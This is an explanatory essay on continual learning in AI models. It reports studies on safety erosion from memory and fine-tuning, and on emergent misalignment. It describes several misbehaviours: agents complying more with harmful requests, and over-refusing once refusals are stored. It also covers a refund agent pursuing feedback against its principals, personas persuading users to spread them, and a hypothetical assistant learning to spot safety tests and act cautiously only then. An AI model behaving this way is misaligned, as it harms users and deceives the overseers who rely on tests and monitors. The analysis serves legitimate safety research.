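*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, published in July 2026, examines what happens when the work itself changes. It tests eight methods on Qwen3-8B. GEPA and ACE change only text, Cartridges and In-place TTT compress context, and the other four (ordinary fine-tuning, SDFT, GRPO and a method the paper calls SDPO) train all of the weights.

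| Kind of change | Test | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| New domains | Tool use, then financial questions, then biology | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance and then lost nearly all of it; only SDFT ended at or above its starting score on all three |
| Changed facts | Three successive sets of changes to Wikipedia | GEPA scored highest on changed facts but got worse on unchanged ones; GRPO improved while keeping the unchanged ones |
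| Gradual drift | Predicting from annual reports whether a share price will rise, for 2015 to 2020 in turn | SDFT improved on later years; GEPA, ACE and GRPO got worse |
| Effects of the agent's own actions | Chains of up to ten dependent steps in a simulated Gmail | ACE and fine-tuning each beat the same model without learning |

The researchers conclude that prompts alone are not enough for most kinds of change, and that the right method depends on the kind. The first result is weaker evidence against text than it looks. GEPA carried a single prompt from stage to stage and rewrote it for each new domain. Each domain required its own answer format, and an answer in the wrong format scored zero. Rewriting the prompt for biology could therefore ruin the finance score even if the model was still as good at finance. An ordinary agent could avoid this by saving the finance prompt in a file and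 loading it when a finance question arrived. Going back is harder with weights, because the developer would have to keep a copy of the model from each stage.

The evidence on changed facts is also thin. Many of the Wikipedia changes turned out to be reformatting or other edits that added no new fact. When the researchers removed these and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the model's knowledge of unchanged facts, but it didn't teach the changed ones either. GRPO still did best overall. On changed facts, GRPO and SDPO both finished at about 0.22 out of 1, compared with 0.17 for the original model. Each set had only 50 test questions. If the 50 test facts were not among the 500 changed facts used for training at each stage, a higher score can't come from learning those facts and might instead reflect a better style of answer.

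On share prices, SDFT reached about 62% accuracy on future years near the end of the sequence, when only one future year remained. That year had 50 test reports, so 62% means 31 correct. Guessing would average 25 correct and reach 31 or more about 6% of the time. The Gmail test isn't a fair comparison of text with weights, because the playbook was used with a 32-billion-parameter model, while the fine-tuned model had 8 billion parameters and learned from a stronger agent's successes. On three-step chains, the playbook raised success from 32.4% to 46.5%, and fine-tuning raised it from zero to 40.0%.

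All four weight-training methods trained for only about 16 steps per stage, so their failure to learn some facts doesn't show that weights can't store them. O'Neill's results with varied examples suggest that the methods would have learned more with better-prepared updates.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

One study found that most of the improvement came from context, and the other found that prompts were not enough. The two studies also used the name SDPO for different methods, although both cite the same paper for it. In Mirtaheri's version, the model learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher that has seen a successful attempt or some feedback. In the July study, the model learns from pairs of its own answers to favour the higher-scoring one in each pair. Their SDPO results appear to conflict, but they shouldn't be combined, and neither is much evidence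 about the other's method.

The July study also changed SDFT by using the model from the end of the previous stage as the teacher, in place of one that sees a demonstration. This pulls the student towards its earlier behaviour, which would help explain why SDFT kept old skills well but was slow to revise old facts.

The larger difference is in what the studies tested. Mirtaheri's agent stayed in one environment, where transcripts of earlier tasks usually apply to later ones, and the researchers did not retest earlier abilities in the main experiment. The July study moved the model between unrelated domains and retested the earlier ones after each move. An approach that depends on relevant examples will look good in the first setting and poor in the second.

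The two studies also gave their systems different experience to learn from. Mirtaheri's agent learned only from its own graded attempts, and its transcripts kept every detail. Most of the July study used prepared questions and answers, which GEPA and ACE condensed into general advice. Results from Continual Learning Bench had already suggested that a full history often works better than condensed notes, so the July study may have tested one of the weaker ways to use text.

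A third comparison favours learning in the weights. CLaaS, which Fallah and colleagues described in June 2026, updates a deployed agent's weights from its experience over a stream of scenarios. Mirtaheri and colleagues report that these updates did better than in-context learning in an online test of adversarial instruction-following. One plausible reason is that following instructions reliably is more a tendency than a piece of information. More text in the context window may not help a model that gives way under pressure, especially when the pressure also comes from text in the window. Mirtaheri and colleagues also mention WHALE, which alternates between changing the software around a model and training its weights. Its developers found that which of the two was more limiting depended on the domain.

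The choice between context and weights therefore depends on the job. For repeated work in one place, context is the better first choice on present evidence, because it gives larger gains from a few examples and requires no training. The case for weight updates is stronger when the goal is to change how the model behaves, when relevant examples no longer fit in the window, or when plenty of graded practice is available. Fast-Slow Training, which combined a changing prompt with weight updates, also did better than reinforcement learning alone. No study has yet followed one system through months of work, the situation the bottleneck argument concerns.

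### What laboratories expected

In August 2025, Dario Amodei said Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which reported both statements in early 2026, said some people wondered whether Anthropic knew something other researchers didn't.

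Researchers outside Anthropic were more cautious. Ali Behrouz, lead author of *Nested Learning*, doubted that his work was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the method probably just made models forget a little less. He said a system that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the results without overwriting old memories. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thought the field was three to five big papers away from a solution.

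By December 2026, no clear public evidence showed that Douglas's prediction had come true for learning in the weights. In June, Patel described the laboratories as betting on longer contexts and more reinforcement learning before release, with almost nothing from use feeding back into the models. Cursor's updates to Composer are an exception, but they cover one kind of work, and people chose the rewards and the tests. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the self-rewriting result in November came from researchers at six American universities, not from a laboratory that sells models. In the July and November studies, durable weight updates were still experimental and were tested on models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Laboratories don't publish everything they can do, so their progress may be greater than their public releases show.

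The forecasts look better if a "satisfying" solution can consist of text. *Prosaic Continual Learning* points out that Amodei himself discussed combining long contexts with good notes on Patel's podcast. Agents now carry useful notes from one session to the next, and Mirtaheri's results show how much a model can gain from past attempts alone. But Zhang and colleagues found that notes a model keeps rewriting can end up making the model worse. In late 2026, text-based learning was useful but unreliable. Amodei's statement gave no date, so nothing in 2026 could refute it. It was also too early to properly test Patel's 2025 forecast that a solution was more than a few years away.

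Laboratories may also have reasons besides forgetting to go slowly with weight updates. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, said in IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that companies rely on fixed weights to build trust, because customers expect a system that worked yesterday to work today. A laboratory that kept separate weights for each customer would also lose the savings from serving many people with one model, and would have to train those weights again for each new release.

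Some researchers are betting that customers will accept this. Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who led the work on LoRA and on sparse memory fine-tuning described earlier, are now at a start-up called Engram. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, Lin argues that models are now limited more by their understanding of new and changing contexts than by their raw intelligence, and that this understanding should go into the weights. This is the company's aim, and it will need support from results in real deployments.

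### The overhang argument

People who agree that AI systems lack continual learning disagree about what would happen if they gained it. Some writers on AI safety think capability could jump suddenly. Models already store more facts than any person knows, and they can often learn a new notation or coding style from a few examples in the context window, but they lack a good way to add what they learn in context to their stored knowledge. On this view, the parts of a much more capable system already exist, and one advance in connecting them could suddenly release a lot of unused ability, usually called an overhang.

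Patel gave a related reason in 2025 for expecting a jump. A person learns one job at a time, but copies of a model could do many jobs and combine what they learned. A thousand copies working eight hours each would gather 8,000 hours of experience in a day, about four years of full-time work for one person. He thought a model with this ability might become superintelligent quite quickly, even without further advances in algorithms. He therefore expected slow progress in the near term, while models lacked this ability, and very fast progress once they had it.

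The size of the jump from better weight updates depends partly on how much of the benefit users already get from text, such as notes and long contexts. In Mirtaheri's experiment, most of the improvement came from rereading old transcripts, and weight updates then added little. If that pattern held for larger models and longer jobs, the jump would be smaller. But it may not hold, since the experiment was short and its weight updates were crude. A method that let models learn quickly from single experiences, as people can, might add much more.

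Combining experience from many copies in one set of weights is harder than collecting it, because new lessons can interfere with old ones. This is already a problem for a single copy. Wang's model forgot much of what it had learned from just 100 passages. A thousand copies would bring back far more lessons than that in a day, and some would contradict each other. Shared notes would avoid the interference in the weights, but the agents would then need to find the right note among millions.

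Progress could also come in stages. A method might first work for a few updates a year, then for weekly ones, and only later for every user and every task. Each stage would be useful enough to sell, which makes a gradual rise more likely than is assumed in the overhang argument. A jump is still possible if one method removes several limits at once, and small experiments can't rule that out.

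## How accumulated experience can change an AI system's behaviour

An AI system that keeps learning after release can pick up tendencies that nobody meant to teach it. People can cause this deliberately by tampering with an agent's memory, but ordinary use might be enough. The argument is:

1. A system's behaviour depends on its weights and on its context, which includes anything it retrieves from memory.
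2. Experience after release can change both the memory and the weights.
3. Nobody selects this experience for its effect on safety.
4. The system's behaviour can therefore drift away from what its developer tested, even without an attacker.

The first step follows from the notation π_θ(y | c, x), and the second applies to agents that both keep notes and train on feedback. The third is mostly true. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good conduct. After release, the tasks come from users, and the feedback mostly reflects whether they got what they wanted. Developers can still filter this experience or choose the rewards, as Cursor does for Composer.

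The fourth step does not establish how far behaviour will drift or in which direction. Experience that was not selected with safety in mind might leave safety unchanged or even improve it, so experiments are needed to measure the effect.

### Harmless memories and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether memories of harmless work make agents less safe. They used two memory methods, Agent Workflow Memory with a fixed store and ReasoningBank, which kept adding lessons as the agent worked. The models' weights never changed. Web agents gathered experience from ordinary WebArena tasks, and household agents from harmless chores in a simulated home. The researchers then measured how often the agents carried out harmful requests. The table shows results for five of the seven models, with and without a fixed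 store of memories.

| Model | BrowserART (web) | Agent-SafetyBench (web) | SafeAgentBench (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% → 50.0% | 56.9% → 63.6% | 21.2% → 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% → 23.0% | 34.6% → 37.7% | 30.1% → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% → 61.0% | 39.7% → 42.5% | 24.5% → 36.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0% → 53.0% | 45.9% → 51.1% | 25.3% → 28.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% → 77.0% | 56.6% → 58.4% | 15.6% → 21.2% |

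The rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Some individual increases could be due to chance. The BrowserART scores are all whole percentages, which suggests a set of about 100 requests, so Claude's rise may amount to only six requests. But chance is unlikely to explain why all 21 rates rose.

Memories also make the prompt longer, and long prompts can make models less reliable whatever they contain. To test whether length was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories in the ReasoningBank agents' prompts with longer system instructions, keeping the prompts the same length. GPT-4o carried out 51% of the BrowserART requests with memories and 38% with longer instructions, close to its original 37%. Claude carried out 22% with memories and 17% with longer instructions, the same as its original rate. So the content of the memories caused the increase, not their length.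 The control doesn't show which part of the content mattered, though. Any worked example of an agent completing a task, including one written by a person, might have had the same effect.

The researchers also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Usually the memory contained a procedure the agent could reuse. Some procedures were generic, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Others were harmless in their original setting but risky elsewhere, such as lighting a flame. The memories described how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them, so they made the agent more likely to act. Retrieving more memories at once made GPT-4o less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Mirtaheri's agents showed a similar bias when transcripts of past successes led them to skip checks.

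In other cases, the memory only helped the agent produce output in the right format. This accounted for 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART but 39% of Claude's in the household tests. These agents may have been just as willing to do harm before they had the memory, but failed because of formatting errors. The rates in the table therefore combine willingness with competence, so an agent can score as less safe just by getting better at its job.

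In the ReasoningBank runs, the agents became less safe early on and did not recover. Real users also make harmful requests, so the researchers added experience from 50 harmful tasks. When GPT-4o stored only the cases in which it had complied, its safety kept getting worse. Storing refusals largely prevented this, even when the memory also held cases of compliance. However, the agent then completed fewer harmless tasks, apparently because it refused too often. A stored refusal seems to encourage refusing much as a stored success encourages acting, whether or not that is appropriate for the new request.

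### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean unintended harm caused by an agent's efforts to improve itself. They looked for it in agents that change their memory, model, tools or workflow.

One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds fixing software bugs and distilling strategies from its attempts. Adding these strategies to its context reduced its refusal rate on requests for harmful code from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. With the strategies, the agent neither refused nor succeeded in about a quarter of cases. The immediate harm therefore increased less than the fall in refusals suggests, although a more capable agent might have succeeded where this one failed.

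Memory can also lead an agent to pursue the wrong goal. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds tend to earn good feedback, so it starts offering them to customers who haven't asked. The pattern is real, but the feedback doesn't reflect what the refunds cost the company.

The researchers tested for this problem with 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. For each case, they wrote a history of actions and feedback by hand and followed it with a new query. In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose the kind of action that had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the company. In one case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. These results show that a misleading history can easily sway a model, but they don't measure how often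 such histories would arise in real use.

The researchers also studied self-training, in which a model learns from tasks that it generates or chooses itself. One such method is Absolute Zero, in which a model invents coding problems and then solves them. The researchers used it to train two small Qwen models for 200 steps, testing each on harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually, although the training did not involve harmful requests. At least one model started as a base model, which has not had the usual safety training, so the result is weak evidence about how such training weakens.

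SEAgent, which learns to operate a computer, is a more relevant case because it could recognise some risks before self-training. In the researchers' examples, it initially refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, but did neither after self-training.

### Safety training under repeated updates

Catastrophic forgetting can erase a model's safety training, just as it can erase anything else the model has learned. In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) measured this in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. They fine-tuned it on five subjects in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. They scored safety by averaging how often the model refused harmful requests, how truthful it was, and how free its answers were from social bias.

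| Method | Start | After medicine | After law | After code | After finance | After science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| LoRA with 10% safety examples | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

SafeAnchor is their defence, and its main steps are:

1. Using 500 safety examples, it calculates the Fisher information to find the directions of weight change that most affect safe behaviour.
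2. During fine-tuning, it removes most or all of the part of each update that lies along those directions.
3. After each subject, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below its original level, it briefly retrains the model on safety examples.

Elastic weight consolidation usually protects weights one at a time, whereas SafeAnchor protects combinations of weights, as the full Fisher matrix did in the two-weight example. In the experiment, protecting these combinations provided most of the benefit. The full method lowered performance on the first three subjects by only about one point.

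SafeAnchor slows the erosion, but the score still falls by about two points per subject. If that continued, the score would fall as far after about 24 subjects as it did after three with ordinary fine-tuning. A company that updated its model every five hours would make 24 updates in five days, although each would probably be much smaller than training on a whole new subject.

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found that safety eroded when they fine-tuned newer models on four harmless datasets in turn. With Qwen2.5-7B, harmful requests succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning and 36.7% on average across the four stages. The finding that safety erodes is better supported than the exact scores in the SafeAnchor study. That study's starting average of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74.2, even if the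 other two results are perfect, but Bach and colleagues report only about 38% to 50% on the same benchmark. Some of the gap may arise because their models had already been fine-tuned and scoring methods differ.

One defence is to leave out the training examples that would change the model most. This means calculating the size of each example's gradient and training only on the 20% of examples closest to the median. Large gradients often come from examples with very short answers, because the model would normally give much longer ones.

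The selection method reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 36.7% to 10.2% with Qwen2.5-7B, and from 44.2% to 18.3% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. Choosing examples at random gave 31.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, so training on less data explains only a little of the improvement. Elastic weight consolidation reduced the rate to 17.4% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only to 40.2% with LLaMA-3.1-8B. The selection method needs about 51% more computation.

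Replaying safety examples can also make a model refuse too much, as storing refusals did for agents with memory. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on programming, German summaries and science questions. In some runs, they mixed 500 safety examples into each task's 5,000 training examples. The safety examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

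Training Mistral-7B directly on the safety examples left its compliance with harmful requests 51.1 points below the original model's, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53.4 points. When the researchers instead trained the model to match the original model's output probabilities on the same examples, harmful compliance fell by only 5.4 points and unnecessary refusals rose by 5.1. This form of distillation mostly preserves the original model's behaviour, including its faults, so it makes more sense when the original was already safe. Scores on the three tasks stayed similar when the researchers combined both methods, so a developer who measured only task performance could miss a large rise in refusals.

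Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting changes to the weights isn't enough even for a single round of fine-tuning. A layer with weights W and input h first computes Wh. If both change slightly, the result changes by approximately

WΔh + ΔWh

Even if a layer's weights barely change (ΔW is close to zero), its output can change if its input does. The method therefore limits changes to both the weights and the model's internal activity. This is a good reason not to protect the weights in just one layer, but a weaker objection to protecting the weights in every layer, because a layer's input for a given prompt can change only if weights in an earlier layer have changed.

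### Emergent misalignment

Erosion makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning can also make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, including questions unrelated to its training examples. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered this when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and called it emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity, although it had been fine-tuned only on code.

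Later researchers produced the effect with incorrect advice in various fields, and even with examples that each look harmless, such as certain aesthetic preferences. They also produced it through reinforcement learning in which a model earned rewards by cheating. The last case is most relevant to continual learning, because a system that trains on its own experience can discover ways to cheat that its developers did not anticipate. Composer's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits began this way, although Cursor reported no broader misalignment.

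Fine-tuning on bad examples does not always cause emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that it occurred consistently in only 2 of 12 open models and was concentrated in models above 200 billion weights. Smaller models can still be vulnerable to some data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

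*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also found that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. Stopping training early prevented misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of the task performance. But when Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, they found no strong case in which a model fitted the narrow data equally well but was better aligned overall. Both results could be right if early stopping works mainly because the model fits the harmful examples less closely.

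One explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a badly behaved character, and fine-tuning strengthens it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by identifying a small set of directions in a model's internal vectors that existed before fine-tuning. When the researchers removed activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Adding the activity to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning. Together, these results are strong evidence that this activity contributes to misalignment in the model studied. Domingues and colleagues still consider the general explanation unsettled, because other researchers have found evidence for different explanations in other models and datasets.

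Misalignment is also hard to measure. Many studies use about fifty questions at most, some fewer than ten, and their results depend on which model judges the answers and the threshold the researchers choose. Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities, which may make its answers look misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore test eight kinds of behaviour separately, on 3,202 items in total, and measure capability alongside them. For almost every harmful dataset, they also train a second model on good answers to the same prompts. These comparison models showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment comes from the bad answers and not from fine-tuning on the subject. The separate tests also showed that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways.

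Most of these experiments used datasets that repeat the same fault. Feedback from real users would be more mixed, which probably makes the effect weaker or less common.

### From changed behaviour to changed values

All these experiments measured what a system did in a test, such as refusing a request or giving an answer that a judge considered misaligned. Some writers predict a deeper change, in which continual learning alters a system's goals and values, meaning what it tries to bring about across many situations. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the online forum LessWrong, describes three ways this could happen.

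First, developers could lose control over how training generalises. Work after release would act as another stage of training, aimed at doing well at whatever job the system has. The post compares this to how work can change people. Lawyers who bill by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and negotiators may become more manipulative. The refund agent and the experiments on emergent misalignment make this the best supported of the three predictions. But they show changes in behaviour, which might disappear when the system's memory or the feedback changes. A change in values should persist and also affect how the system acts in unfamiliar situations.

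The second possibility is that an agent revises its goals by thinking about them. The writer Seth Herd predicted this in a 2025 LessWrong post, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*. The post builds on value systematisation, which the researcher Richard Ngo defines as coming to treat existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. For example, someone with ordinary moral views might decide that they all come down to maximising welfare, and become a utilitarian. This can lead people to care more about animals, but also to extreme conclusions that almost everyone would reject.

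An agent might start to reflect in this way because its goals conflict. For example, it might find that being honest with a user would make it less helpful, and conclude that helpfulness matters more. If the agent saves this conclusion to memory, the conclusion can affect later sessions and become the starting point for further reasoning. Developers may also encourage reflection. In its constitution for Claude, which describes the character it wants the model to have, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

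One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The post replies that good planning includes questioning subgoals, so a capable agent will already have the habit of questioning goals. It concedes that this habit may not extend to the agent's most basic goals, and that other researchers disagree about what would trigger value systematisation. The case for this prediction rests on arguments and analogies, and no experiments show it happening.

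Third, values could spread between copies of a model through shared memory. Alex Mallen, another writer on AI safety, argues that this would favour the values of agents that want long-term influence, because they have a reason to pass their values on to future copies, while most other agents do not. These values could therefore become common in the shared memory even if they start out rare, and Mallen thinks most of them are dangerous.

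A copy that wants to spread a value succeeds only if other copies retrieve its notes and act on them before someone deletes them. Suppose ten copies have such a value, and each passes it to an average of 1.5 new copies before people delete its notes. The next three generations would contain about 15, 23 and 34 affected copies. If each passed it to an average of only 0.8 new copies, those generations would contain about 8, 6 and 5. Mallen's argument therefore depends on how freely copies share memory and how well people monitor that memory.

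Something similar has happened on a small scale without shared memory. Adele Lopez has described chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts that could recreate the personas elsewhere. People had to copy the text from one conversation to another, whereas agents with a shared memory could pass it on directly.

### Reasons the drift may be limited

Developers use character training to give a model stable traits, such as honesty and concern for users. The LessWrong post expresses cautious optimism that such training will become harder to override. A company that updates a model's weights could also add a little character training each day before releasing the new version, much as Cursor retrains and checks Composer. The replay experiments suggest that regular retraining can prevent erosion but can also make a model refuse too much. The experiments measured only refusals, so it remains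 uncertain whether retraining would preserve honesty or good judgement equally well.

If an agent stores what it learns as text, people could more easily notice a change, because they or a monitoring model can look for worrying notes and delete them. Researchers call changes stored this way legible updates. Developers can also use bounded updates, which limit how far a system can change from the version they tested.

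Reading the notes would work well for finding an explicit conclusion, such as a rule that helpfulness matters more than honesty. It would work less well for Zhao's agents, because each memory from their harmless tasks was harmless on its own. A reader would have found ordinary instructions for using websites or doing chores. A developer would have to test the agent with the memories loaded to discover their effect on safety. The LessWrong post acknowledges another disadvantage of text. An agent could copy its files to start another agent with the same personality, without needing access to the model's weights.

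Continual learning could also improve alignment. If an agent misbehaved in a situation its developers had not foreseen, they could correct it soon afterwards instead of waiting for the next model. An honest agent with a detailed record of its actions could also explain them more accurately. The experiments with stored refusals show that new experience can make an agent safer as well as less safe. But those agents also became less useful, and according to the post, it is unclear whether methods that teach new skills well will teach values equally well.

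## Testing and correcting a system that keeps changing

Developers do most of their safety testing before release, so they can miss drift that begins afterwards. Release testing relies on a simple inference:

1. The tested version behaves acceptably.
2. The system that people use is the tested version.
3. Therefore, the system that people use behaves acceptably.

Testing before release relies on two premises: that a system's behaviour on the tests predicts its behaviour on other inputs, and that the system people use behaves like the one tested. The first is uncertain even for a model that never changes, because tests cover only a small sample of what people will ask. Learning after release weakens the second. In the notation of Pacchiardi and colleagues, testers measure p(· | z₀, x), the distribution of responses to input x when the system is in its release state, z₀. After months of use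 the state has become z, and users get answers from p(· | z, x). The test results still apply if z equals z₀, or if the difference hardly affects behaviour.

How far z can move depends on where the system stores what it learns. A frozen system stays at z₀. A system that learns only in context leaves z₀ during a conversation and returns to it when the session ends, so testers can explore much of the range with long conversations. A system with external memory starts each session with whatever earlier sessions stored. Its weights are still the ones that were tested, so clearing the memory restores the tested system. Once the weights change, the developer can restore the tested system only from a saved copy.

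### Too many states to test

A million users with separate memories can put a system into a million different states. If each memory changes once a day, that makes 365 million states a year. If testing each state took one processor an hour, testing them all would keep about 42,000 processors busy all year. Testing every possible state in advance would be harder still, because a memory that could hold any combination of 30 notes would have about 1.07 billion possible states.

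Most of these states differ in ways that don't matter for safety, such as whether the user prefers replies in German, so a developer could test a random sample. If 3,000 sampled memories caused no problem, the developer could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of all memories did. But among a million users, that could still mean up to about 1,000 people were affected. The results would also apply only to the day the sample was taken, and a developer can't take the sample before release because the memories don't exist yet.

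The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show how a test result could go out of date even if nobody attacks the system. CodeBot's weights update whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. It becomes better at exploiting vulnerabilities because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons. When users object to its refusals, often with good reason, it learns to refuse less. It might also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions typical of safety tests and answer them more cautiously than other questions.

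Experiments support part of this story, since safety training can erode even when a model learns from harmless examples. It is more speculative that CodeBot would learn to recognise tests. Notes can also make a test result out of date. Zhao's agents became more willing to carry out harmful requests even with fixed weights, whereas the Oxford analysis treats memory as a separate and easier problem because the weights stay the same.

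Continual updates would also complicate investigations. If CodeBot caused harm after six months, investigators would have to determine whether the harm came from its original training, something it learned later, or both. A version name would no longer identify one set of weights, so investigators would need a record of what the system learned and when.

### Testing how a system develops

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the path a system takes as it learns. (Fazl Barez, who wrote the Oxford analysis, is one of the paper's co-authors, so the two works are not independent.) They describe behaviour through a profile of capabilities and propensities, much as psychologists describe people through traits instead of listing everything that has happened to them. Evaluators would build sandboxes, which are controlled environments for long series of sessions:

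1. Many copies of the system work through different experiences. Evaluators write the inputs in advance, simulate users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own tasks.
2. Each copy receives feedback from fixed rules, a simulated person or its own reflection, and learns from it as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the evaluators switch off learning and test the copy's capabilities and propensities.
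4. They switch learning back on and continue.

The results would show which profiles a system can reach and how likely it is to reach each one. They would also provide training data for a monitor, a program that forecasts a system's future profile from its current state and upcoming inputs. For example, testing 1,000 copies of a coding assistant ten times each would give 10,000 measurements. A monitor trained on them might learn that assistants whose users often overrule refusals later refuse less, and alert the developer before a deployed assistant changes in this way.

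The forecasts should be calibrated, so that events given a 90% chance happen about 90% of the time. The mapping would matter most for ordinary drift, because it estimates how often normal use leads to bad outcomes, while forecasting would matter most when someone is deliberately steering the system.

The paper proposes this method but reports no experiments with it. It cites a Bayesian model by Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context. Predicting this is much easier than predicting how behaviour changes over months of updates to memory or weights.

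### Why forecasts might fail

A monitor can forecast well only if similar systems with similar experiences end up behaving similarly. But learning systems might be chaotic, like the weather, so that tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose two copies of an assistant differ by 0.001 on some measure, and the difference doubles every ten sessions. After 100 sessions, the difference would be about 1. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 100 more sessions.

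A system could also have several attractors, which are patterns of behaviour that it settles into and rarely leaves. Stored content can create these patterns by influencing what the system retrieves and then stores next. The experiments on stored refusals offer tentative evidence of this, since past refusals encouraged new ones. Even if every copy in the sandbox settled into a good pattern, a rare series of inputs might lead a released copy into a worse one.

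Pacchiardi and colleagues call both problems plausible but have not shown that either occurs in current systems. They also acknowledge that tests can reveal these problems but cannot rule them out, however many copies behave as expected. Two copies that diverge can demonstrate chaos, and one copy that settles somewhere new can reveal another attractor. An attacker could also search for inputs that trigger these problems.

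They suggest that developers design systems to be easier to forecast. One option is a contractive update rule, such as the averaging rule w ← w + η(x − w), which brings different states closer together when they receive the same inputs. If η is 0.1 and two copies start with different values of w, each shared observation reduces the gap by 10%, and after 22 observations only about a tenth remains. But the influence of an old lesson fades at the same rate. This forgetting is part of what makes a contractive system predictable, and it is hard to reconcile with durable learning.

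Developers could also stop a system from learning beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable, or pause or reverse learning when a monitor's confidence drops. Another option is to change what motivates the system to explore. A system driven by curiosity would reach more of the states that testers want to map, but its path would be harder to predict. One driven to avoid surprise would be easier to predict but would reach fewer of those states, and it might get stuck in an attractor.

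The paper also answers several objections. One is that output filters already catch harmful answers. The paper replies that filters will remain useful for clear cases, such as toxic language, but may miss new capabilities and tendencies because developers calibrate them on the version they released. Another is that developers already fine-tune and attack their models before release to see what they could become. The paper accepts that the aim is similar, but says that current tests ignore information about how people will use the system.

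Researchers who study online learning, in which a system learns from data as it arrives, often test the system after every step. This works for a system that learns a few well-defined tasks, but not for a general assistant that learns separately for each user. Critics may also doubt that any general-purpose learning system can avoid chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that such critics could be right and say only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair reply, but it means their proposal might not work for the systems where it is most needed.

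### Methods built for a fixed model

In the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (CoLLAS 2025), Stephanie Chan identifies two groups of safety methods that assume a model stays the same. One is safety analysis, including benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and the model cards that report the results. The other is alignment training, which uses instructions and feedback from people or other models to shape behaviour. Developers normally do both before release, and Chan considers both too expensive to repeat continually.

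The problem grows with the number of models, how often they update and how much each update changes. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute. That would produce about 263 million versions a year, and nobody could write a full model card for each. A single shared model that changed once a month would produce 12.

Chan's claim about alignment training seems too strong. Repeating the whole process would be impractical, but developers can make smaller repairs. Cursor already retrains and checks Composer every few hours, and SafeAnchor retrains a model briefly when its refusal rate falls too far. These smaller repairs may not preserve everything the model learned in its original training.

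Some existing methods might still work. Classifiers can check inputs and outputs while a system is in use. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can do about as well as a language model with a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic testing checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so testers don't need an up-to-date answer key. For example, a self-driving car should follow traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even if those laws have changed since its release. But a car that ignored red lights at all hours would also pass that test. Chan says these methods have not yet been applied to continual learning and probably won't be enough.

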